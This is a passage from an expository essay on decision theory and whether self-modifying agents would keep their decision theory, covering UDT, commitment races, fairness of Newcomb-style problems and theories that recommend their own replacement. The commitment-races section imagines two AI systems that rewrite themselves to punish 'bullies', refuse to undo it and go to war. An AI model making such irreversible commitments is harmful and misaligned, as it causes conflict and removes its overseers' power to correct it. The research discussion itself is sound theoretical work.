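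Demski also describes a problem, Troll Bridge, that he thinks no choice of early stage would solve. His agent occasionally tries a random policy to learn what its policies achieve. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it during such a trial, but never otherwise, so crossing on purpose is safe. According to a proof sketch that Demski says he has not checked in detail, the agent will eventually use Löb's theorem to conclude that crossing is bad. From then on it crosses only during trials, when the troll does blow up the bridge, so experience seems to confirm its belief. Such an agent would see no reason to edit itself to cross, so it would be stable because of a false belief.

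### Learning from calculations as from evidence

In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues take up Dai's worry about early stages that are too short. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that does what it would have committed to at the start is following nearly arbitrary judgments. They want the agent to use its later calculations unless it has a good reason not to. They model this with the mugging with demonstration flips. If Omega's decision takes the flips into account, the best policy pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11; otherwise, it always pays.

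The agent starts out treating every bias as equally likely, so after seeing k heads in n flips, it should put the probability of heads on the next flip at p = (k + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in nine flips, p is exactly 10/11, so the agent is indifferent if Omega takes the flips into account. After ten heads in ten flips, p is 11/12 and the agent should refuse.

If Omega instead responds to the agent's overall chance of paying, the strength of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the agent adds a sequence of flips with probability q to the sequences after which it pays. Omega's probability of paying then rises by q. Tails has an overall probability of one half, so this is worth 0.5 × q × $100, or $50 × q. The cost is $10 × q × p, which can't exceed $10 × q. Paying is therefore the better policy after any sequence, even a thousand heads in a row.

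So a UDT agent takes the flips into account exactly when Omega does. More generally, it acts as if it had updated on an observation whenever its response to that observation doesn't appreciably affect how likely other observations are or how well it does after them. If an agent could treat the steps of a calculation the same way, its bad early beliefs would do little harm. It would rely on what it had worked out, except where someone's prediction depended on what it would have done if the calculation had come out differently.

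Nobody has yet shown how to build such an agent. Thinking shifts an agent's beliefs about many things a little at a time, whereas a coin flip is a definite event. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's whole set of current beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an act to each possible set. But a sentence listing all these beliefs is far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has devised an unpublished modification of logical induction that handles such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further rules to keep the agent's expectations coherent, this modification would support a version of UDT 1.0 and a more realistic tiling theorem. Until someone proves this, whether the agent would want to modify itself remains an open question.

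### Commitment races

So far, the agent has faced a predictor who does not compete with it. The difficulty grows when two agents can each predict the other and each gains by committing first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

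Kokotajlo calls agents that care only about the future consequences of their acts both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever the victim is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats no matter who started it. Each therefore wants to commit first. An agent that works out the other's commitment before making its own has moved second, even if it did so purely by thinking and commits earlier in time, so further thought can weaken its position.

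Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects agents to have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. But two agents can each do it before learning about the other. Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is committing at the same moment, and expects to swerve if she waits. Her expected loss is 0.5 if she commits (5% of the 10 she would lose in a crash) and 1 if she waits. Both drivers therefore commit, and each loses 10 when they crash.

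Agents that try to be fair can have the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand excessive, and they go to war. Neither would undo its commitment, because each meant it to hold whatever happened.

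The natural objection is that such capable agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents have the incentive to commit early on, when they may not yet be so capable. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself. He isn't certain the problem is a big one.

Later proposals have not removed it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) recommended that an agent commit itself before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), is studying changes to the way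 agents bargain that would leave all of them better off than they would otherwise be. It also plans to find out what could prevent agents from making such changes, and a hasty commitment is an obvious candidate.

### Updatelessness as a trade-off

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that these troubles have a common source, a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns can respond well to more situations, but others can exploit that dependence. In the game of Chicken, for example, if one driver will swerve whenever the other drives on, the other has a reason to drive on. Committing never to swerve removes that incentive, but leads to a crash if the other driver has made the same commitment.

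Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on the essay, that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't harm it. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes. But it must decide from its early beliefs which facts its actions should depend on, and those beliefs may be wrong. Agents with different early beliefs may also choose conflicting policies. The agent can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Yudkowsky's objection would be sufficient for an agent whose early beliefs were good enough to obey, but an agent with little time to think can't count on having such beliefs.

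Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent ignores its observations but updates on its calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, but refuses to pay when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has already calculated. The commenter accepts this loss, and says the agent could precommit or build another agent where such cases matter. The agent would therefore still want to modify itself in some situations, as an EDT agent does when it expects to face transparent boxes. Soto also doubts that there is a sharp line between observations and calculations.

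Soto thinks that only a completely updateless agent never gains from being able to commit itself, but that complete updatelessness is a bad idea because the agent would be stuck with its earliest beliefs. An agent that is updateless about only some facts will sometimes have a reason to change itself. Soto allows that most facts may be safe to learn in practice, and that sensible agents may usually coordinate, but he doesn't think the theory guarantees it.

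### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An agent with limited time may leave some possibilities out of its prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it first thinks of one. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that this prior ranks best among those still available.

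Their example is a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as above. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, after foreseeing perfectly how she will respond. If her policy is to drive straight whatever he does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. But some predictors are crazy and never swerve. If c is the prior probability of a crazy one, this policy has an expected payoff of −10c. A policy of swerving when he drives straight has a payoff of −1, since a normal predictor will exploit it by driving straight. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if c is above one tenth.

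Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors, and her policy is always to drive on. She then sees the predictor drive on, which she had considered impossible, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going and crashes. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half from the start, her old policy is worth −5, so she swerves.

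She still isn't updating in the ordinary sense, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about what kind of predictor he is. If she decided that c should have been 5%, driving on would be worth −0.5 by her revised prior, and she would do it. An agent that updated would reason that a normal predictor facing this policy would have swerved, conclude that this one is crazy, and get out of the way.

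An open-minded Alice can be exploited, because a normal predictor can deliberately drive on to give her the idea. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that revises its policy except when doing so would make it exploitable in this way. That agent would keep driving on even if the value of doing so was −5 under its revised prior. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploitable.

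They leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. A popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about, but critics reply that a new idea can be a reason to change those ratios too. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that arguments that support the same rule for responding to new evidence support different rules for responding to new possibilities. Two open-minded agents with the same history could therefore revise their priors differently without either making a clear mistake.

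According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded only for one or more of three reasons: open-mindedness might take more computation, the agent might expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or other agents might treat it differently. For instance, a closed-minded policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The third reason often applies in the bargaining problems that motivated the proposal, so open-mindedness doesn't guarantee stability.

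Demski defends open-minded updatelessness because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains a good deal of nonsense. His example in *In defense of open-minded UDT* is an agent whose prior assigns equal probability to living on Earth and living in a world of lizards, who reward agents for having a policy of refusing counterfactual muggings. Paying Omega on Earth has an expected value of $45. If the lizards' reward is larger, a UDT agent refuses on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. A commenter replied that such cases show a need for better philosophy about which priors to have, rather than a conflict between updatelessness and learning.

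Demski expects an agent with such a prior to rewrite itself. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent can evaluate every complete policy, including policies that make full use of its later beliefs. An agent with limited computing power can't list in advance all the beliefs it might come to hold, but it can still expect them to be better than its present ones. Giving its later self a new prior may then take less computation than working out, from the old prior, how to respond to each set of beliefs that self might have.

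## Which decision problems are a fair test of stability?

A large enough bribe or serious enough threat can give an agent a reason to replace its decision theory, whichever theory it follows. Critics who object that CDT recommends its own replacement therefore need to explain why Newcomb's problem counts against a theory when a bribe or threat doesn't.

### The Alphabetical Box

Yudkowsky addresses this difficulty with a problem he calls the Alphabetical Box. An agent must choose between Box A, which holds $1,000, and Box B, which holds $2,000. A superintelligent being that can read the agent's thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent takes Box A specifically because it comes first in the alphabet. Taking Box A to save her won't work, because the agent would then be choosing by consequences.

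A human parent might be unable to stop thinking about the consequences, but a program that can edit its own code could make itself take the alphabetically first box, without working out what will follow, for one hour on one date. An expected utility maximizer will make this edit, which costs $1,000 and saves its daughter. In a gentler version, a predictor puts a million dollars in Box A only if she expects the agent to choose alphabetically. If Box B still holds $2,000 and she is always right, an agent that keeps maximizing gets $2,000, so the edit is worth $998,000.

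This is true whichever kind of expected utility the agent maximizes. A UDT agent can adopt a policy of taking Box A, but the box will be empty if the agent chose that policy by comparing expected utilities. Yudkowsky would think less of an algorithm that refused to modify itself to save the daughter, so he can't require that a rational agent never want a different algorithm. A stable theory can also be a bad one. He jokes that an agent that chose everything alphabetically, including its decision theory, would be consistent under reflection, because no theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

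### "Why ain't you rich?"

Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is just another Alphabetical Box. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper responded to the taunt that causal theorists would be rich if they were as smart as they think. They argued that irrational people will get rich if someone predicts behavior well and pays for irrationality. Carlsmith adds that it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything when powerful beings reward irrationality. If one of them pays millions to anybody who believes that Paris is in Ohio, the belief may be worth acquiring even though it is false. He concludes that anyone arguing from self-modification has to specify which modifications or problems the argument relies on.

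James Joyce, another causal theorist, developed the reply in 1999 through two characters. Irene refused the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. Rachel explains that the predictor knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits she wishes she were Irene's type, but only because Irene's options included a million dollars, and she still thinks Irene chose badly.

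Yudkowsky answers that Rachel could have had those options without sharing any of Irene's beliefs or reasoning, as long as she was someone who would refuse the $1,000. Newcomb's predictor considers only which choice an agent will make, not which theory it follows, so an agent that took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet would also find the million. He contrasts this with a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and always leaves the box empty for them. Q's followers would do badly whatever they chose, and everyone, including them, should take both boxes.

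Gibbard and Harper's second argument is based on a version in which people see what is in the first box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars there, and only 100 of these take the $1,000. If getting rich were a sign of rationality, it would be rational to leave the $1,000, which Gibbard and Harper consider absurd. Yudkowsky replies that leaving it looks absurd only by the standards of the theories under examination. An agent that could rewrite itself beforehand would arrange to leave the $1,000. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the debate over such strange-looking recommendations has reached an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions.

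### Same decision, same payoff

Yudkowsky defines a class of "decision-determined" problems to separate Newcomb's problem from the Alphabetical Box. In these problems, the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except its decisions, which may include ones it hasn't made yet. All agents that make the same decision therefore have the same prospects, however they reached it. He regards such problems as fair, so if a theory predictably does worse than others on them, the fault lies with the theory rather than the problem.

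Newcomb's problem passes this test. The payoff depends on the agent's decision twice, when the predictor fills the box and when the agent chooses. The Alphabetical Box fails because, of two agents who both take Box A, one can keep her daughter while the other loses hers. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails, because Nozick adds in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to toss a coin. Someone who took one box because of a coin toss would then do worse than someone who took it after reflection. Yudkowsky assumes instead that the predictor is equally reliable for every way of deciding.

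Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on the rule that produces the payoffs, and a record of past payoffs can be misleading. Suppose everyone who chose vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who chose vaccine B was sick for a month. In this record, the choice alone seems to determine the length of the illness. But people with a certain gene would be sick for only a day after vaccine B, and by coincidence none of them has ever chosen it. The problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome also depends on a person's genes. A record can also make a decision-determined problem look as if it isn't one. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, some people who take one box get a million and others get nothing, but the problem is still decision-determined because they all had the same chances.

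### Decisions that never come up

Yudkowsky's definition allows the payoff to depend only on decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, and an agent that sees tails never has to make that decision. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that would take both boxes may never see the full box. Taken strictly, the definition excludes both problems, although Yudkowsky uses the transparent boxes as a test of reflective consistency.

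Both problems pass if we widen "decision" to "policy", since two agents with the same policy have the same prospects in each. The stability proof for UDT 1.1 assumes roughly this kind of fairness. But the wider test also passes problems that its supporters would rather exclude. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to agents that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A policy covers every situation an agent might meet, so this payoff depends only on the agent's policy. A UDT agent that expected to meet the mind reader but not Newcomb's predictor would adopt a policy of taking both boxes and collect the money without modifying itself.

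Yudkowsky and Soares count the mind reader as unfair. They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior "in the dilemma at hand". Whether a problem is fair therefore depends a good deal on how it is described, since a description could treat the mind reader and the boxes as one dilemma or as two.

In a footnote, they raise a harder case, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent. Suppose the host shows the copy two buttons, notes which one it presses, and pays $100 to any player who presses the other. Players who press the same button get the same payoff, so the game is decision-determined. But the FDT agent can't win, because it sees the same situation as the copy and so presses the same button. A program that always presses left wins if the copy pressed right. The FDT agent would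 therefore pay up to $100 beforehand for an edit that made it press the button its old code wouldn't. A host could build a similar game around any agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way.

This limits Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can systematically outperform his ideal agent Gloria on decision-determined problems if she knows how the payoffs depend on decisions. In a game built around a copy of her, she couldn't know this. If she knew which button paid, she would press it, but the copy would have pressed it too, so the other button would pay instead.

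Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare its result with a CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent. But they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, and they acknowledge that they have no formal criterion of fairness.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a partial result for modal UDT, a form of proof-based UDT, on problems where agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. On any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory of the same formal type, provided modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove the rival's action and outcome. But how strong the axioms must be depends on the problem and the rival. The game with the copy shows why no single agent of this type can be the best on every problem.

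### Who draws the line?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that FDT's supporters claim it does best on fair problems but can't define that class of problems or explain why it is interesting. He also thinks the comparison begs the question. Causal theorists calculate that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected utility, so they don't accept that FDT does better there by the measure that matters.

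A causal theorist could set her own limit and count only action-determined problems as fair, meaning those in which only the agent's actual acts matter. Yudkowsky supplies an argument she could use. We make decisions to choose acts with good effects, so a predictor who responds to a decision before anyone acts on it is exploiting a side effect. Responding to a decision this way is like paying people for believing that the sky is green.

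He answers with Parfit's driver in the desert. In his version, the rescue costs her $20 in food and gas, and she wants the $100 that the traveler promises. She wants to pick up travelers who will pay and leave the rest. She has no views about rationality and isn't trying to reward or punish it. People try to predict each other in this way all the time, so there is reason to care about decision-determined problems even if one doesn't like FDT. The example doesn't settle how an agent should choose in such problems.

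Yudkowsky and Soares defend the line between fair and unfair problems differently. They say that an agent might not control which decision procedure it runs, but it does control what it does. This is less convincing for an agent that can rewrite its own code, since it controls both. The two problems still differ, however, because an agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem without editing its code, by predictably taking one box, whereas an agent that keeps maximizing expected utility can't satisfy the alphabetical being whichever box it chooses.

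In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski tries to avoid having to define fairness. He represents a problem as a one-player game tree, which records the chance events, the player's choices, and which situations the player can't tell apart. A perfect prediction can appear in the tree as an earlier point where the player makes the same choice without knowing that it is the earlier one. The tree can't record how the player reasons, so it can't represent an unfair problem.

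People can agree on the tree and still disagree about what makes a plan good. UDT evaluates plans from the start of the game, while CDT evaluates each choice from the point where the player makes it, so each theory is optimal by its own standard. Demski argues that the theories are still not equal, because CDT and EDT agents would often choose to use FDT for later problems, while an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT.

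### Predictors who go by other signs

The driver in the desert also shows that real problems are seldom purely decision-determined. Yudkowsky concedes that some people blush more easily than others because of how they reason, and that some sincerely expect to pay and then don't. He calls such a problem "decision-contaminated", meaning that the agent's decision influences the outcome, but so do other traits of the agent.

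With the figures used earlier, where the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, a UDT agent that pays her has an expected loss of $10,990. An agent that sincerely believed it would pay, but then kept the money, would pass the lie test just as often and have an expected loss of $10,000. The UDT agent would pay up to $990 to become such a self-deceiver. Yudkowsky notes that if people could adopt such algorithms, a wise driver would ignore their beliefs and look for other signs that they would pay. Until drivers did so, even a UDT agent would have a reason to change itself.

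MacAskill points out that a predictor may know almost nothing about how an agent reasons. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. She might also go by the person's past behavior. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat these correlations as merely statistical and take both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT. Demski replies that it isn't clear anyone should take one box when the prediction methods are so weak.

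These predictors are a bigger problem for the case for FDT than for stability. If the predictor looks only at nationality, no edit to the agent's code will change her prediction, so neither a CDT agent nor an FDT agent has a reason to edit itself. If she looks only at past conduct, a CDT agent doesn't need to edit itself either, as in the earlier ten-round example.

It can also be unclear whether something predicts an agent's choice or is merely correlated with it. MacAskill describes a brain lesion that makes people inclined to take one box and also leads to money in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the lesion isn't predicting anything. If the money instead comes from a person who looks for the lesion and pays those it will cause to take one box, FDT presumably recommends taking one. In intermediate cases, this person hardly understands what she is doing, and somewhere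 among those cases a tiny change reverses FDT's advice. Demski answers that CDT's advice can also flip when a small change alters what causes what. This is a reasonable reply on behalf of FDT, but in the same cases it is also unclear whether the problem is a fair test.

### Which algorithm is it?

MacAskill goes further and doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each sum. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers instead of negative ones, the two calculators are doing the same calculation in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

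The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates it. Whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the simulation's outputs. FDT recommends taking one box if she has and both if she hasn't. A more generous account of when two systems run the same algorithm wouldn't help, because if some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

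Demski grants that this is a serious challenge and agrees that a good account must not have consequences like the one about the economy. He replies that he needs facts about computation anyway, for instance to judge whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that what would follow from a different output could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many theorists, though he would prefer less indeterminacy.

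Yudkowsky's test of fairness is less exposed to this objection than FDT is. If two agents take Box A and get different outcomes, anyone can see that this is unfair without identifying the algorithm either one runs. An FDT agent, however, must work out what else would be different if its algorithm had another output. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. That supposition isn't mathematically impossible, since there could be agents who choose the option, whatever theory they follow. It is also close to Yudkowsky's definition, which refers to the sort of decision an agent makes.

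### Stable on which problems?

A claim that a theory is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of problems the agent expects to face. The comparison below holds under the assumptions of the earlier proofs and uses "updateless theories" to mean those that rank whole policies, such as UDT 1.1.

| What the payoff may depend on, as far as the agent is concerned | Theories that are reflectively consistent |
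|---|---|
| What it has actually done | CDT, TDT, updateless theories |
| Any decision it definitely faces, including later ones | TDT, updateless theories |
| Its whole policy | Updateless theories |
| How it reasons | No theory that judges successors only by results |

Each class includes the ones above it. The second and third rows need an exception for games that reward an agent for differing from a copy of its own code. The entry for TDT is based on Yudkowsky's informal argument that a TDT agent with full knowledge of a decision-determined problem does what Gloria would do.

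EDT doesn't fit the table because it can be inconsistent even in the first row. In Newcomb's Soda, the payoff depends only on which soda the agent drank and which ice cream it ate, yet an EDT agent would pay to bind itself to vanilla. If the agent's acts are evidence only about what they cause, EDT agrees with CDT and is consistent wherever CDT is.

A real agent is likely to face problems from every row. Whether it would modify its decision theory depends partly on how well others can see the way it thinks and how much that affects how they treat it.

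## Is it a fault in a theory to recommend its own replacement?

Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky's test, yet a CDT agent that expects to face it would pay to replace its own decision theory. How much this counts against CDT depends on what a decision theory is for. If a theory is only a standard for which acts are rational, then editing its own code is just another rational act for the agent. But if a theory is a tool for getting what the agent wants, then CDT itself implies that a different theory would serve the agent better.

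### A theory's verdict on itself

Skyrms described the test in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world" and pointed out that a rule might recommend itself for one world and a conflicting rule for another. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, because they think a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. They therefore object to CDT and EDT on the grounds that agents who follow these theories would pay to bind themselves to other choices.

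Nobody can reasonably require that a theory never recommend its own replacement. Meacham describes an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but also knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. A rule of always betting on heads would serve her better than any theory that works from her later beliefs. Someone who values only happiness, but expects to end up valuing only money, has a similar reason to constrain her later choices. Meacham therefore limits the requirement to agents who expect to revise their beliefs by conditional probability, keep the same utilities and follow the theory without error. CDT and EDT still violate this limited requirement in some problems.

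Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a correct theory must pass such a test. A decision theory sorts options into permissible and impermissible ones. Suppose a theory sorts them all correctly and forbids its own use. It would then be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational. Pettigrew thinks this is impossible, at least for an ideal agent who can always work out what the theory recommends.

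He prefers this test to the usual way of attacking a theory, which is to describe a series of choices in which its followers lose money. A theory that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Weighing the situations against each other requires a decision theory, and using any theory other than the one being tested would beg the question.

Pettigrew argues against theories that depart from expected utility, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. In Buchak's theory, an agent calculates an option's value by starting with the utility of its worst outcome. For each better outcome, the agent adds the improvement in utility over the next-worst outcome, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and R expresses the agent's attitude to risk. This is ordinary expected utility if R(p) = p, whereas an agent with R(p) = p² is cautious.

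A small example shows how the cautious agent can reject its own theory. With probability 75% it will receive 10 units of utility whatever it does. Otherwise it will choose between 1 unit for certain and a gamble that gives 1.5 units with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. When it faces the choice, the gamble is worth 0.8² × 1.5 = 0.96, so it takes the certain unit. Beforehand, a policy of taking the certain unit is worth 1 + 0.75² × 9 = 6.0625 and a policy of gambling is worth 0.95² × 1.5 + 0.75² × 8.5 = 6.135, so it would rather be an agent that gambles.

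Pettigrew finds the same pattern by computer for several risk functions, assuming the agent is equally likely to face any of a wide range of problems with two options. In his main case, an agent with R(p) = p² would prefer an exponent between 1.2 and 2, which would make it a little less cautious. Expected utility theory does not recommend its own replacement. In every problem, an agent that maximizes expected utility picks an option with at least as high an expectation as the one a rival theory would pick, so its average over all the problems it might face is at least as high too.

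This proof covers only the version of expected utility theory in which the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice, and Pettigrew leaves CDT and EDT for future work. His model also scores a theory in each state by the utility of the option it selects there. This score omits part of the theory's effect if Newcomb's predictor has not yet read the agent's code, because the theory then affects what is in the box as well as what the agent takes. CDT therefore fails Pettigrew's test on Monday in the story of the weekly visit. By Thursday the predictor has filled the box, so a CDT agent can treat its contents as a fixed state, the proof applies, and CDT passes.

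His more general argument doesn't rely on this model, but a causal theorist can reject its premise. If a billionaire paid people to stop using the correct theory, it would be irrational to keep using that theory. So the premise can be relied on only where a theory affects how well the agent does solely through the agent's choices, as Buchak's does in the example above. On Monday, using CDT has another effect, because the predictor will see it. Whether this answers Pettigrew depends on whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test, which the two sides dispute.

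### The best act and the best disposition

Some causal theorists accept that their theory's advice changes over time and don't consider this a fault. In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered her information. He argued that an agent should commit itself to taking one box in the first stage and take both boxes in the second. Nearly all the money depends on the first stage. Joyce likewise thinks that the wish to be a one-boxer is a reason to change only while a change could still affect the prediction.

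In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory, and he argued that this doesn't make it false. In an example he took from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer move him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but this doesn't make the man's behavior under its influence rational.

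MacAskill applies the same distinction to CDT. According to Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he holds that CDT can be used to evaluate acts, rules, personalities and dispositions, each by what it would cause. The best disposition to have on Monday may then lead to an inferior act on Friday. Schwarz also distinguishes how to act from what kind of agent it would be advantageous to be. A commenter on Schmied's essay compares this to the familiar conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging moral rules by theirs.

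MacAskill's Bomb problem shows why the separation is attractive. In Schmied's version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which would take her hours to clean up. The left-hand box could have been empty, but she sees that it holds a bomb that would burn her to death. Omega, now long dead, would have put that bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing it. Omega makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

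FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. Before Omega made its prediction, a policy of doing so carried a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise saved her the cleaning. Even if burning were as bad as a quadrillion (10¹⁵) cleanings, the risk would be, in expectation, only a billionth as bad as one cleaning, so she would gladly have bound herself to the policy. Now taking the box means burning to death to avoid some sweeping, and Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls the recommendation "insane". Someone who separates acts from dispositions can say that the disposition was worth having but the act would be terrible, whereas a supporter of FDT has to say that the act is right as well.

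The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to perform the acts that express it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses a family of arguments like this, according to which an act is rational if it accords with a beneficial way of deliberating, even when it goes against what the agent now prefers.

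By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed his claim to say that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. A traveler whom the driver has rescued from the desert should still pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. But if Bob steals from Alice despite her threat, she should not hunt him down, because that would leave her worse off than if she had never threatened him. By the same test, the person facing the live bomb should take the glitter. Gauthier's later view therefore gives only partial support to a theory on which agents should always do what they would earlier have committed to doing.

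Separating acts from dispositions is most natural for humans, who have limited control over their dispositions but constantly have to choose acts. The separation has an odd result for a program that can edit itself. CDT might be the true theory of which acts are rational, yet an agent that expected to face predictors would use it only once, to choose a successor. Parfit could accept this because he did not think a true theory has to be useful to believe, but Yudkowsky and Soares cannot, because they want a theory for building agents.

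### Eve and the apple

Another defense is that the fault lies in the agent's circumstances. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrated it in 2004 with a problem called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her. Otherwise, she can stay.

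Suppose Eve believes that accepting one piece has no bearing on which others she accepts. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled even if she declines this one. If she is going to take finitely many, accepting this one won't get her expelled. Either way she gains by accepting it, so CDT and EDT both recommend that she does, and the same reasoning applies to every piece. She eats the whole apple and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. She could have stopped after a hundred pieces, having eaten nearly the whole apple, and stayed in Eden.

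Nobody in this story predicts or copies Eve, so CDT can recommend its own replacement even without a Newcomblike problem. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that a CDT agent without predictors has no reason to change, which assumed a finite number of decisions. If Eve could bind herself before the first offer, both theories would let her settle on some large finite number of pieces. No number is best, because one more piece is always slightly better.

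Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the ability to bind oneself can be very valuable, and that rational agents who lack it can be exploited in some situations. Meacham generalizes this into his Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He uses "binding" to mean having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. Willpower would not help, because an agent with perfect willpower who follows CDT at every step eats the same pieces.

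The principle also excuses EDT in a betting problem from Arntzenius. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. An EDT agent that hears it will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one that hears it will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses $7 on average over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and wins $7 on average. An EDT agent that could commit to its bets before hearing the predictor would also bet on the Yankees.

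But the principle doesn't defend CDT against the complaint about Newcomb's problem, since even a CDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes if the predictor acted before the agent existed. So the principle, which Arntzenius and his colleagues suggested in defense of standard decision theory, strengthens the case for EDT over CDT.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options than one that cannot, and so faces a different problem. The fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't excuse the advice the theory gives her when she can't. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks that this excuses a theory's bad advice to ignorant agents.

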